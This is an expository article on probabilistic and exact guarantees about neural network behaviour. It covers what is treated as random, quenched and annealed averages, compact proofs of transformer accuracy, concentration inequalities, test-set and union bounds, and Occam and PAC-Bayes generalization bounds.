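# Probabilistic proofs about neural networks and what they must assume about the weights

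## What exact and probabilistic guarantees claim

A neural network is a function that turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Engineers now build neural networks into systems for autonomous driving and aircraft collision avoidance, where a good score on a test set gives little assurance. Researchers in neural network verification look for proofs instead.

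An exact guarantee, such as "accuracy on this input distribution is at least 95%", holds for the given weights with no chance of failure. A probabilistic guarantee holds with a stated probability, or on average, over an explicit random draw. Researchers turn to probabilistic guarantees largely because exact proofs about all but small networks are too long or too weak. The reader has to find out what was drawn at random, because "with high probability" can refer to several quite different draws.

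### The network, its inputs and the target

One of the plainest architectures is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which alternates matrix multiplication with a simple nonlinear step. With two hidden layers it computes

M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)).

Here x is a list of n numbers, each W is an n-by-n matrix of weights, and φ acts on each number separately. The usual choice of φ, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of this form with up to 12 hidden layers and a width n of up to 256. A network with four hidden layers of width 256 has five matrices and 327,680 weights. Nothing in the formula is random, so the same x always gives the same output.

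A guarantee about typical behaviour is a claim about an average, so it must specify an input distribution, the probability distribution from which the inputs are assumed to come. In theoretical work this is often a formula. Wu and colleagues, who did their work at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, use independent Gaussian inputs. No one can write down a formula for the messages that people send to a chatbot, and the Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that such distributions often exist only implicitly, through a large number of points. In such cases, even a soundly proved theorem about Gaussian inputs concerns a substitute for the inputs of interest.

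The target quantity is the number that the guarantee bounds. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it in a general form. For a network M, a distribution D over inputs t with their labels l, and a scoring function f, they look for a number b such that

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b, with (l, t) from D.

The left-hand side is the expected score, which is the accuracy if f gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If f instead gives 1 for a dangerous output and 0 otherwise, the expected score is the failure rate, and the goal is an upper bound instead of a lower one.

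### One claim in three forms

Gross and colleagues study a network small enough to make the differences clear, a one-layer transformer (the attention-based architecture behind language models) that takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. They trained it 151 times from different random seeds. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, all equally likely under their input distribution, and a computer can test every one. An example of a claim about this network is "accuracy is at least 99%".

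The exact guarantee is that this network answers at least 99% of the 16,777,216 sequences correctly. The brute-force proof is to run the network on every sequence and count the correct answers. The expected score here is an ordinary average of 16.8 million zeros and ones, and the "distribution" only gives them equal weight. Gross and colleagues also construct shorter proofs. Each combines a computation on the weights with a general argument that the result never exceeds the true score for any network of that architecture, so it doesn't matter where the weights came from.

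Now let the probability run over sampled inputs. Draw 152,019 sequences independently and uniformly, run the network on those, and announce "at least 99%" if it gets at least 99.5% of them right. The number comes from a standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality: with

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

independent samples, the observed fraction lies within ε of the true one, except with probability at most β. Here ε is 0.005 and β is 0.001. The procedure uses fewer than 1% of the sequences, and it has at most one chance in a thousand of certifying a network whose accuracy is below 99%.

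The average accuracy of the 151 networks, 99.92%, implies a probability over weights. Their average error rate is 0.08%, so at most about 8% of them can have an error rate of 1% or more, because a larger group would by itself push the average above 0.08%. A network picked at random from the 151 therefore has at least 99% accuracy with a probability of roughly 92% or more, and this can be said without running it. But the probability describes the collection, and any particular network in it either reaches 99% accuracy or does not.

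Whether a network with fixed weights reaches 99% accuracy is a definite fact, like whether 97 is prime. Assigning a probability to it has no meaning until someone specifies what is being drawn at random.

### What can be random

Six things can play the part of the random draw. Each needs its own assumption and supports its own conclusion.

| What is random | What one has to assume | What follows for the network in hand |
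|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | Future inputs come from the stated input distribution | A bound on its failure rate over that distribution, with no verdict on any single input |
| The prover's coin flips | The random choices are independent of one another and of the network | The claim about this network is true, unless this run of the procedure was one of the few that mislead |
| Noise that someone adds to inputs or weights | The system in use adds the same noise | A statement about the noisy version of the network |
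| Initial weights | The weights came from the stated distribution, and nothing has altered or picked them since | Most networks from that distribution satisfy the claim; this one may be an exception |
| The whole training run | The seed was random, and nobody chose this run after seeing the result | Most runs of this training procedure satisfy the claim; this one may be an exception |
| An observer's uncertainty | No unnoticed pattern bears on the answer | A best estimate, open to revision |

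Random test inputs and the prover's coin flips often occur together, so a single theorem carries two probabilities. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox that checks whether a network's output lands in a chosen safe set with probability at least 1 − Δ over the inputs, with confidence 1 − β over the samples drawn. In one example, a small network receives inputs from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and the toolbox checks whether the output stays within 20,000 of the origin in 99.9% of cases. At 99.9% confidence and ε = 0.001, the inequality above requires 3,800,452 samples, while an alternative, scenario optimization, requires 12,510. The set passes under both methods. Both also allow the user to shrink it, to a radius of about 767 with the inequality and about 16,221 with scenario optimization.

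The two radii come with different guarantees. The smaller one contained 99.9% of the samples, but after subtracting the tolerance of 0.001, the inequality proves only that it contains 99.8% of the true distribution. Scenario optimization uses the largest output among the samples as its radius and proves that this contains 99.9% of the true distribution. Because the tails are so heavy, that difference of a tenth of a percentage point may account for much of the gap between the radii.

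Unlike the other entries in the table, the prover's coin flips require no assumption about the object under test. For example, the standard randomized test for prime numbers picks "bases" at random, and a composite number passes one round with probability at most 1/4, so it passes k rounds with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. This bound holds for every composite number, including one chosen by an adversary. Most composites pass far less often, but it isn't safe to assume this of a number of unknown origin.

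The confidence level describes how often the procedure misleads, which can differ from the share of certified networks that are bad. If the procedure misleads in one run in a thousand and someone tests only bad networks, certificates will be rare, but all of them will be false.

Verifiers combine these probabilities in several ways, and their labels do not always make clear how. The method in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) runs random points from an input region through the network and records the smallest and largest value at each neuron. It uses these values to derive bounds that hold, at a chosen confidence, for at least a fraction R of the region. The bounds may fail on the rest of the region, which could include an input that an attacker can exploit. *BaB-prob* (2025) describes its verifier as "sound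 and complete", which normally implies certainty, but its experiments estimate the necessary probabilities by Monte Carlo sampling (averaging over random draws) and certify the decision with statistical confidence.

Other work called probabilistic verification gives exact guarantees. A network's failure rate over a stated input distribution is a definite number, and these methods bound it with certainty. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output by finding safe and unsafe parts of the input space. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) gives guaranteed bounds on the whole output distribution of a fixed network.

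*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a guarantee for a classifier g built from an image classifier f. Given an image, g returns the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise is added to that image. The theorem gives a radius within which no change to the image can alter g's answer. It assumes nothing about f, but it certifies only g, so a user who runs f without the noise has no certificate. The radius depends on how often f returns each class under noise. Nobody can compute those frequencies exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling, and the certificate then has a small probability of being wrong, which the user can choose.

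A network counts as a random draw only if its initial weights or training run are random. An argument that treats it this way needs a reference distribution, from which the weights are assumed to come. Wu and colleagues draw each weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common way to initialize weights before training. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* treats training as a function T that maps a string of random bits s to the weights T(s). These bits fix the initialization and the choice of training data. The post conjectures that an estimator given a suitable explanation of the network's structure can match the accuracy of random sampling. One version of the conjecture covers every possible setting of the weights. In another, an algorithm must find the explanation alongside training, and the error must be small only on average over s, so even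 a proof of this version would allow large errors on some seeds.

A probability can express an observer's uncertainty about something fixed, without any random draw. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* estimates that 1/10 of the digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as uniformly random, although they are as fixed as a network's weights. The estimate is reasonable, but a newly noticed pattern could overturn it.

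### Quenched and annealed averages

When both inputs and weights can vary, "the average output" is ambiguous. Wu and colleagues distinguish the two meanings with terms from statistical physics. The quenched average is taken over inputs for fixed weights, and the annealed average is taken over the choice of weights. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) traces the terms to materials with internal disorder. The annealed average is right when the disorder changes about as fast as everything else, because one should then average over both together, while frozen disorder requires the quenched average.

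An MLP with a single hidden layer shows how much the annealed and quenched averages can differ. The entries of its last matrix are symmetric around zero under the reference distribution, so the annealed average of each output is exactly zero for every input, whatever the actual weights are. In a wide ReLU network with Gaussian inputs, the quenched average is typically about 0.8 away from zero, positive for some networks and negative for others. Wu and colleagues estimate this quenched average, and their algorithm needs the actual weights to do so. They note that most of the theory of wide random networks instead fixes the input and studies how the output varies over random weights.

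An annealed average can be wrong for every network in the collection. If 99 networks out of 100 never fail and the last one always fails, the annealed failure rate is 1%, a rate that none of them has. *Statistical physics of inference* describes the same effect, in which rare but large fluctuations dominate the average. It gives a case where the annealed calculation yields a free energy of 1, although nearly every large system has a free energy of 2.

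The gap sometimes closes in large systems. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) compares networks that apply the same weights at every step with an annealed version that redraws them each time. In simulations, the weight strength at which activity stops dying out varied from one fixed weight matrix to the next, most of all in small networks, and approached the annealed prediction as the networks grew. The network size needed depends on the weight distribution, since this transition point settled quickly for Gaussian weights but kept drifting slowly when the distribution allowed a few very large weights.

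Terms like "quenched" need care, since *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the dataset quenched and averages over the weights. Stating plainly what is fixed and what varies avoids confusion.

### From an average over networks to one network

The main theorem of Wu and colleagues uses both averages. Given weights θ, their estimator returns G(θ) as an estimate of the quenched average m(θ). The theorem bounds e², the mean of the squared error (G(θ) − m(θ))² over random θ, but a user has one network and wants to know the error on that network.

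Markov's inequality goes part of the way. It says that if a quantity Z is never negative, the probability that Z is at least a cannot exceed E[Z]/a. Let Z be the squared error and set a = 100e². Then

P(|G(θ) − m(θ)| ≥ 10e) ≤ e² / (100e²) = 1%.

If the mean squared error across the networks is e², at most 1% of them can have an error of 10e or more. Each such network has a squared error of at least 100e², so if more than 1% of networks had errors that large, the mean would exceed e². By the same arithmetic, at most 25% of networks have an error of 2e or more, and at most 0.01% have an error of 100e or more. No tighter bound is possible without further information, because if 1% of networks err by exactly 10e and the rest have no error, the mean squared error is exactly e².

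Wu and colleagues measure error in units where the network's output has variance 1. In these units, averaging over N sampled inputs gives a mean squared error of 1/N. An estimator as accurate as averaging 10,000 samples has e = 0.01, and Markov's inequality then allows up to one network in a hundred to have an error of 0.1 or more, which is about the typical error with 100 samples.

One also has to know e. The theorem holds in the limit of large width, for polynomial activation functions and with an unspecified constant, so it gives no value of e at width 256. The experiments give one, but the main comparisons average over five random seeds. If 1% of networks were bad, five independent draws would include none of them about 95% of the time, and the measured average could then be well below the true one.

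Markov's inequality limits the number of exceptions but doesn't identify them, so it can't show whether a particular network is among the 1%. If someone draws a single network from the reference distribution, the estimate will be off by 10e or more in at most 1% of cases. If they draw a thousand and keep the one with the most striking behaviour, ten of the candidates may be exceptions, and they could easily have picked one of those. Training searches through weights on a far larger scale. Testing the chosen network on sampled inputs gives a guarantee that needs no assumption about the weights, but if the failure rate is far below 1/N, N samples will usually contain no failures.

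## Why exact proofs become too long or too weak

An exact proof about average behaviour has to account for every possible input. One way is to run the network on each input, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. A shorter proof has to handle many inputs together, using a description of the network that is simpler than its weights, and anything the description omits weakens the guarantee. Gross and colleagues measured this trade-off on 151 transformers that find the largest of four numbers, a task small enough that running the network on every input is feasible.

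### A computation and a theorem

Each of their proofs pairs a computation C on the weights with a theorem that, for every network M′ with this architecture,

C(M′) ≤ E[f(l, M′(t))].

The right-hand side is the accuracy of M′. Running C on the actual weights gives the bound, and the proof consists of the theorem and the record of that run. The theorem is short compared with the list of weights, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in C. They do not count the effort of studying the network to design C.

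A computation that always returns zero gives a valid but useless lower bound on a network's accuracy. Brute force, at the other extreme, runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. Running the network on half of the inputs and counting the rest as failures gives a lower bound of at most 50%. Proving a higher bound with the same amount of computation requires some knowledge of how the network works.

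Some parts of a network always remain unexplained, and a proof must hold whatever those parts do. Gross and colleagues set them to the values most harmful to accuracy, which they call "pessimal ablation". Interpretability researchers usually use a milder ablation, such as replacing a part with zeros. When Gross and colleagues used this milder kind on the part of the attention mechanism that depends on the order of the numbers, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The part appears to do nothing useful, but a worst-case bound must still allow for the most damage that something of its size could do.

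### From 2⁴⁷ operations to 2²¹

The networks all solve the task in much the same way. A network gives each number in the sequence an attention score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share by about 3.4 relative to the others, so the largest number usually receives most of the attention. The network then copies what it attends to, so the largest number becomes the output. The last number in the sequence also has a small effect on the output through what Gross and colleagues call the direct path.

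Brute force takes an estimated 2⁴⁷ operations. The "cubic" proof, whose number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here 64), takes 2²⁵, about four million times fewer. It relies on a theorem about simpler sequences built from the original using only its largest number, its last number and at most one other value. If the network is right on all of these, it is also right on the original. To cover (5, 20, 41, 17), for instance, the proof checks sequences such as (5, 5, 41, 17) and (20, 20, 41, 17). It also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers. Any sequence that fails these stricter tests counts as an error, even if the network gets it right, so the proven accuracy falls to 0.953.

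The saving in computation grows quickly with sequence length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than any computer could perform. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and proves an average accuracy of 88.4%.

A proof that uses less than cubic compute cannot examine every combination of three values. It has to find the worst case for each part of the network separately, even when those worst cases could never occur together. Suppose one part contributes +10 when the largest number is odd and −10 when it is even, while another does the opposite. Their sum is always zero, but adding their separate minimums gives −20. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimums, which recovers the exact answer in this example. This raises the sub-cubic proof's lower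 bound from 0.349 to 0.702.

| Proof | Estimated operations | Unexplained dimensions | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.702 |
| Cheapest treatment of attention scores | 2²¹ | 2¹² | 0.316 |
| Same, with a cheap treatment of the direct path | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.283 |

The unexplained dimensions are the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour given the proof's structural assumptions. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers, while shorter proofs need far fewer.

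The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic one, but the accuracy it proves is 25 percentage points lower. The last two proofs save almost no computation on a network this small. However, for the parts of the network they handle efficiently, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights, which would matter for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000. None of the proofs achieves this for the copying step, which Gross and colleagues could not bound efficiently.

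The networks' real accuracy is the same in every row, so the decline measures what the proofs fail to capture. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that matched the simplified description more closely.

### How small errors compound

Most of the loss in the last two rows comes from the attention scores. These form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the network might attend to. The table is the product of four smaller matrices and is nearly "rank one", meaning that each entry is close to a row value times a column value. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the largest singular value, which measures the strength of this main pattern, is about 7,440, and the next largest is just under 15.

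Computing the whole table would show that the remainder is small, but this requires multiplying the four matrices, which takes too much computation for the fastest proofs. Gross and colleagues instead separate the one or two strongest patterns from each matrix and handle them exactly. This leaves four residual matrices that look like random noise. Their product is an error, and the proof must bound how much this error can change one score relative to another in the same row. The true maximum change is 1.85, and the available methods give very different bounds.

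| Method | Limit on the change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four residual matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them, then apply an inequality for differences within a row | 5.67 |
| Use the largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 |
| Use the largest singular value of each matrix separately | 43 |
| Apply the row inequality one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Use the Frobenius norm of each matrix (the root of the sum of its squared entries) | 2,732 |

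In the same units, the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, and those of 0 and 63 by roughly 400. An error of 1.85 is therefore too small to make the network attend to the wrong neighbour. An error of 97 could reverse the order of numbers up to about 14 apart, and a limit of 2,732 doesn't rule out the network attending more to 0 than to 63. When both proofs handle the direct path with a method that takes little compute, replacing the partly multiplied bound with the one-matrix-at-a-time bound lowers this network's proven accuracy from 0.635 to 0.293.

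The fourth row of the table shows how this happens. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its largest singular value is the greatest stretch. For the four residual matrices these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. For any two matrices A and B,

σ₁(AB) ≤ σ₁(A) σ₁(B),

so the product can stretch a direction by at most about 30. The limit of 43 is this figure times √2, because comparing two entries in a row involves a vector of length √2. But the product reaches 30 only if the direction that each matrix stretches most comes out aligned with the direction that the next one stretches most, three times in a row. Unrelated matrices almost never line up like this, and the real maximum stretch is 7.6. The obvious way to prove that they don't line up is to multiply them, which is the step that the short proof must avoid.

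The overestimates multiply as well. Here the bound on the stretch is four times too large after three multiplications, a factor of about 1.6 each time. At the same rate, it would be more than a million times too large after thirty. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, studying those networks harder would not produce a short exact proof.

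### Later compact proofs

Unlike the networks above, the transformers in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) contain a ReLU layer. They add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. Their attention is fixed, so an MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons does the computation. Earlier researchers had described this layer's inputs and outputs without explaining how it turns one into the other.

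Yip and colleagues find that the layer approximates an integral. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the integral is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)),

taken over a full circle, where k is one of a handful of frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, and adding the neurons' outputs approximates the area.

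This explanation leads to a short proof. The part of the curve that needs bounding never has a slope steeper than 2, so the error of each rectangle depends only on its width and position. Adding up these errors gives a single limit on the total error for all a, b and c, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of neurons. In the main network, the limit is between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is between 3% and 5%. The calculation treats all the errors as if they had the same sign. They partly cancel where the rectangles are too dense in one place and too sparse next to it, but Yip and colleagues know of no quick way to compute by how much.

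They count any error limit below 100% as informative, but the limit covers only one layer and doesn't translate directly into an accuracy for the whole network. They also trained 151 networks from different seeds, and in 100 of them every neuron's input and output frequencies matched, as the explanation requires. Those 100 networks gave 358 combinations of network and frequency. The real errors were below 10% in 82% of these combinations, and within that group the median limit on the integration error was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive method.

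*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies compact proofs to networks that compute group operations, which generalize addition. The proofs gave bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which they failed did not fit the proposed explanation. A weak bound can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right but the proof's worst-case treatment of small errors is too pessimistic.

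In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Filan asked Gross, the lead researcher on the original study, what had been learned from such small problems. Gross replied that the techniques for bounding matrix errors had carried over unchanged to both later studies, and that nonlinear layers were the hardest to compress. He was also starting to apply the approach to a small language model using a crosscoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's internal activity as a combination of features. He thought the resulting bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless the number of features came close to the number of data points.

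### A thousand small errors

Suppose a network differs from its simplified description by 1,000 errors that add together, each at most 0.01 in size. With no further information, the total could be as large as 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. A typical-case bound can be smaller, but it requires assumptions about the errors.

Now suppose that the errors are independent random draws with mean zero. Hoeffding's inequality says that for n such errors of size at most c, the probability that their sum reaches t satisfies

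P(sum ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2nc²)).

Here 2nc² is 0.2. For t = 1.7 the right-hand side is exp(−14.45), so the probability that the total exceeds 1.7 is less than one in a million. The bound has fallen from 10 to 1.7. Both bounds assume the size limit of 0.01, but the lower one depends on three further assumptions.

One assumption behind the one-in-a-million figure is that the errors are random. In a trained network they are fixed, so the figure is relevant only if there is reason to treat them as a typical draw from a reference distribution.

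The errors must also have mean zero. If they averaged 0.002, a fifth of the maximum size, their expected total would be 2, which is above the supposed limit.

Independence is the most demanding assumption. Suppose that each error has a standard deviation of σ = 0.01, which with a maximum size of 0.01 means that it is either +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is

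nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ².

With ρ = 0, the variance is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.32. With ρ = 0.1, the second term adds 9.99 to the variance, and the standard deviation rises to 3.2. The increase is this large because there are almost 500,000 pairs, even though a correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice in any one of them.

The correlation doesn't determine how often the total exceeds 1.7. If all the errors take the same sign in 10% of draws and are independent in the rest, each pair has a correlation of 0.1, and the total reaches +10, the worst case, in 5% of draws. Alternatively, a shared influence could make every error more likely to be positive in half the draws and more likely to be negative in the other half. If this influence has the right strength, the correlation is again 0.1, but the total exceeds 1.7 about half the time.

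Even zero correlation between errors does not guarantee a small total. Suppose all the errors have the same sign in one draw out of a thousand, and exactly 500 are positive and 500 negative in every other draw. No two errors are correlated, yet their total reaches a magnitude of 10 once in a thousand draws. Hoeffding's inequality assumes full independence, which excludes this case and any other pattern among many errors that checking pairs would not detect.

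### What a probabilistic proof would need

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might move from worst-case ablations to typical-case guarantees. One of their experiments shows the possible gain. They replaced the entries of the four residual matrices with random values 100 times and measured the largest change in attention scores each time. This change averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Shuffling the real entries and drawing new ones from a normal distribution gave almost the same result.

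The true value for the trained network is 1.85. The random matrices give a much closer estimate than any of the worst-case limits that take little compute, but the estimate is about four standard deviations too low. A typical-case bound set three standard deviations above the random average would be 1.70, which is false for this network. Gross and colleagues find that the errors are larger for larger numbers, and they suspect that the training data is responsible. When the largest number in a sequence is high, the runner-up tends to be further behind, so there is less pressure during training to remove noise there. If so, training left a pattern in error that seemed random.

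In the interview, Gross calls randomness the biggest obstacle to proofs about networks. One response is to change the network, and he was advising projects that try to train away useless noise. Such training can't remove interference from parts of the network that are useful elsewhere. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular and so barely interfere, but confirming this requires checking every pair. For such cases, he suggests rearranging the network so that the directions follow a systematic pattern that a short proof can use.

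Filan also asked why one shouldn't just multiply the matrices. Gross agreed that this would be feasible even in large networks. But when nonlinear steps sit between the matrices, a proof has to consider all the ways those steps might interact.

Filan then proposed computing randomly chosen entries of the product and inferring that the rest are probably small. The only randomness would be in the prover's choice of entries. Gross called this a great approach and said he was looking for someone to work on it. He had started with exact proofs because they avoid questions about randomness and about independence between procedures.

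Several paths through a network can use the same matrix, so anyone writing a probabilistic proof must decide whether to draw separate samples for each path or share them, and whether to treat the matrices as independent. They also need a rule for combining the results from different paths into a claim about the output. Gross had not worked through the details, but he thought that even the most naive version might work. He wanted to see experiments on how the number of samples, the length of the remaining proof and the tightness of the bound trade off against one another.

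He sees heuristic arguments similarly, as exact proofs for the parts of a network whose structure is known and probabilistic estimates for the rest. He stressed that this is not the view of the Alignment Research Center, which funded the original study and has its own heuristic account of the same network.

Filan proposed sampling the entries. If 50 randomly chosen entries are all small, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 6% of all the entries are large. But the exact proofs above need a limit on the largest difference in a row, which a single unseen entry could exceed, so the rest of the argument would have to hold even with a few large errors.

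## Guarantees that assume nothing about where the weights came from

Like Filan's suggestion of checking randomly chosen matrix entries, testing a network on randomly drawn inputs gives a guarantee for weights from any source, as long as nobody picks or changes the weights after seeing the test inputs. PAC-Bayes bounds also hold for weights from any source, and they use the training data instead of a separate test set. However, they apply to a network with noise added to its weights, and extending them to the original network takes extra work.

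### Testing fixed weights on random inputs

Let p be a network's failure rate over the input distribution, and let p̂ be the fraction of failures on N inputs drawn independently from that distribution. Because the weights are fixed, each test fails independently with the same probability p, so p̂ differs from p only by chance.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the network fails on input i and 0 otherwise. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

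P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λNε) · E[exp(λ Σ(Zᵢ − p))].

Because the inputs are independent, the expectation is a product of N equal factors. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8), since Zᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most exp(N(λ²/8 − λε)), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2Nε²). The same argument covers errors in the other direction, so

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

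Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the sample-size formula used earlier, N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). Estimating the failure rate to within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence requires ln(40) / 0.0002, or about 18,450 tests. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of tests. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a network with a trillion weights needs no more tests than one with a hundred.

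We can get a much better bound if the network passes every test. A network with failure rate p passes N tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). If p is above ln(1/δ)/N, this probability is below δ. After 10,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 1.2% from the same result, because it allows for as much random variation as a fair coin would produce, which is far more than rare failures produce.

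*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends an exact calculation that works for any number of failures. Given k failures in N tests, it finds the largest failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would still have probability at least δ. For 38 failures in 100 tests, at 90% confidence, the exact calculation puts the failure rate between 30% and 47%, compared with 26% to 50% from Hoeffding's inequality. Langford also warns against the common practice of reporting the observed rate plus or minus two standard deviations. If there are no failures, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so this method implies that the classifier never fails.

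### How a test can mislead

These bounds assume that the test inputs are independent draws from the distribution the network will face in use. Langford calls this the only unverifiable assumption in his framework. His example is a weather forecaster tested on past days, which are only roughly independent.

Dependence between inputs can greatly reduce the value of a test. Suppose someone writes 100 templates and generates 100 prompts from each. If failures depend only on the template, the 10,000 prompts amount to 100 tests. A result with no failures then shows only that the failure rate is below 3%, rather than below the 0.03% that 10,000 independent prompts would show.

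A shift in the inputs causes a different problem. Suppose 1% of the inputs in use come from a source the test never covered, and the network fails on all of them. Its overall failure rate could then be about 1.03%, even though the bound of 3 in 10,000 was correct for the tested distribution. More tests from that distribution would not reveal the extra failures.

The bounds also require the weights to be fixed before anyone sees the test inputs. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 networks that each fail on 6 inputs in 10,000, and tests them all on the same 10,000 inputs. Each network has a 0.25% chance of showing no failures, so on average two or three will show none. If the developer picks one of these and applies the zero-failure bound, they will claim a failure rate below 3 in 10,000 for a network whose true rate is 6 in 10,000.

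The remedy is to make the bound hold for all the candidates at once. If each of m networks has at most a δ/m chance of misleading the developer, the chance that any of them does is at most δ. This "union bound" holds even if the networks' failures are related. Using it means replacing δ with δ/m in the formulas above, which has surprisingly little effect because m appears only inside a logarithm.

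| Networks to choose from | Tests for ±1 point at 95% | Failure rate ruled out by 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,445 | 3.0 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 29,958 | 5.3 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 52,984 | 9.9 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87,522 | 16.8 in 10,000 |

The number of candidates, m, is hard to count when a developer uses test results to decide what to try next, because it has to include every network they might have ended up with under different results. If they learn only "better" or "worse" in each of twenty rounds, there are up to 2²⁰ possible final networks, or about a million. If they see the accuracy to four digits each time, there are up to 10⁸⁰, and a margin of 1 point requires about 940,000 test inputs. Testing the final network on fresh inputs avoids the correction for multiple candidates.

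Very rare failures are hard to rule out by testing, even when the test is run perfectly. A bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate would still allow 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Showing with 95% confidence that a network fails less than once in a million inputs takes about 3 million random tests with no failures, and a reliable way to recognize a failure. No method that only observes outputs on random inputs can do much better, which is one reason to try to estimate rare failures from the weights.

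### Counting every network that training could produce

Training examples can't serve as an ordinary test set, because training chose the weights to do well on them. But the correction for choosing among m networks still works if m is the number of networks that training could have produced. This number is finite because a computer stores each weight with a limited number of bits. The resulting bound holds however training picks the network.

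Researchers have proved such a bound in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof mechanically. Their theorem treats training as an unknown function from data to weights, so it applies to a network trained with ordinary software. They tested it on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, which had one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units and was trained on 240,000 images.

In one version, each weight takes one of four values. Describing the whole network takes 15,944 bits, so m is 2¹⁵⁹⁴⁴. The logarithm of this is about 11,050, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

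√(11,050 / (2 × 240,000)) ≈ 0.152.

The network's training accuracy of 92.5% guarantees an accuracy of 77% on new images. With 16 bits per weight, training accuracy rises to 95.8%, but the margin between measured and guaranteed accuracy grows to 42.9 points, so the guarantee falls to 53%. Testing this second network on 40,000 separate images guarantees 94% accuracy, with a margin of only 1.6 points even at a failure probability of about one in a billion.

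Machine checking removes the risk of a mistake in the derivation, apart from errors in Coq itself or in what the proof assumes, which here includes two standard inequalities from information theory. Coq can't check whether the images were drawn independently from the distribution of use. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) extends this kind of formal proof to more general theory. It uses another proof assistant, Lean, to prove a bound based on how well a class of functions can fit random labels. This kind of bound can also handle infinitely many candidate functions.

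The union bound doesn't have to treat all networks equally. In what Langford calls the Occam's Razor bound, the prover gives each network c a weight P(c) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Network c then gets a share δP(c) of the allowed failure probability. Its error rate is at most its training error plus

√((ln(1/P(c)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where n is the number of training examples. A prover can give more weight to networks with short descriptions, for example by setting P(c) to 2⁻ᵇ for a network that takes b bits to describe. If training then finds a network that compresses well, the bound will be tighter. If not, the bound will be weak but still true.

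### PAC-Bayes bounds

The Occam's Razor bound gives no guarantee if the weights are real numbers and P is a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, because any exact setting of the weights then has probability zero and ln(1/P(c)) is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this problem by certifying a distribution over networks instead of a single network.

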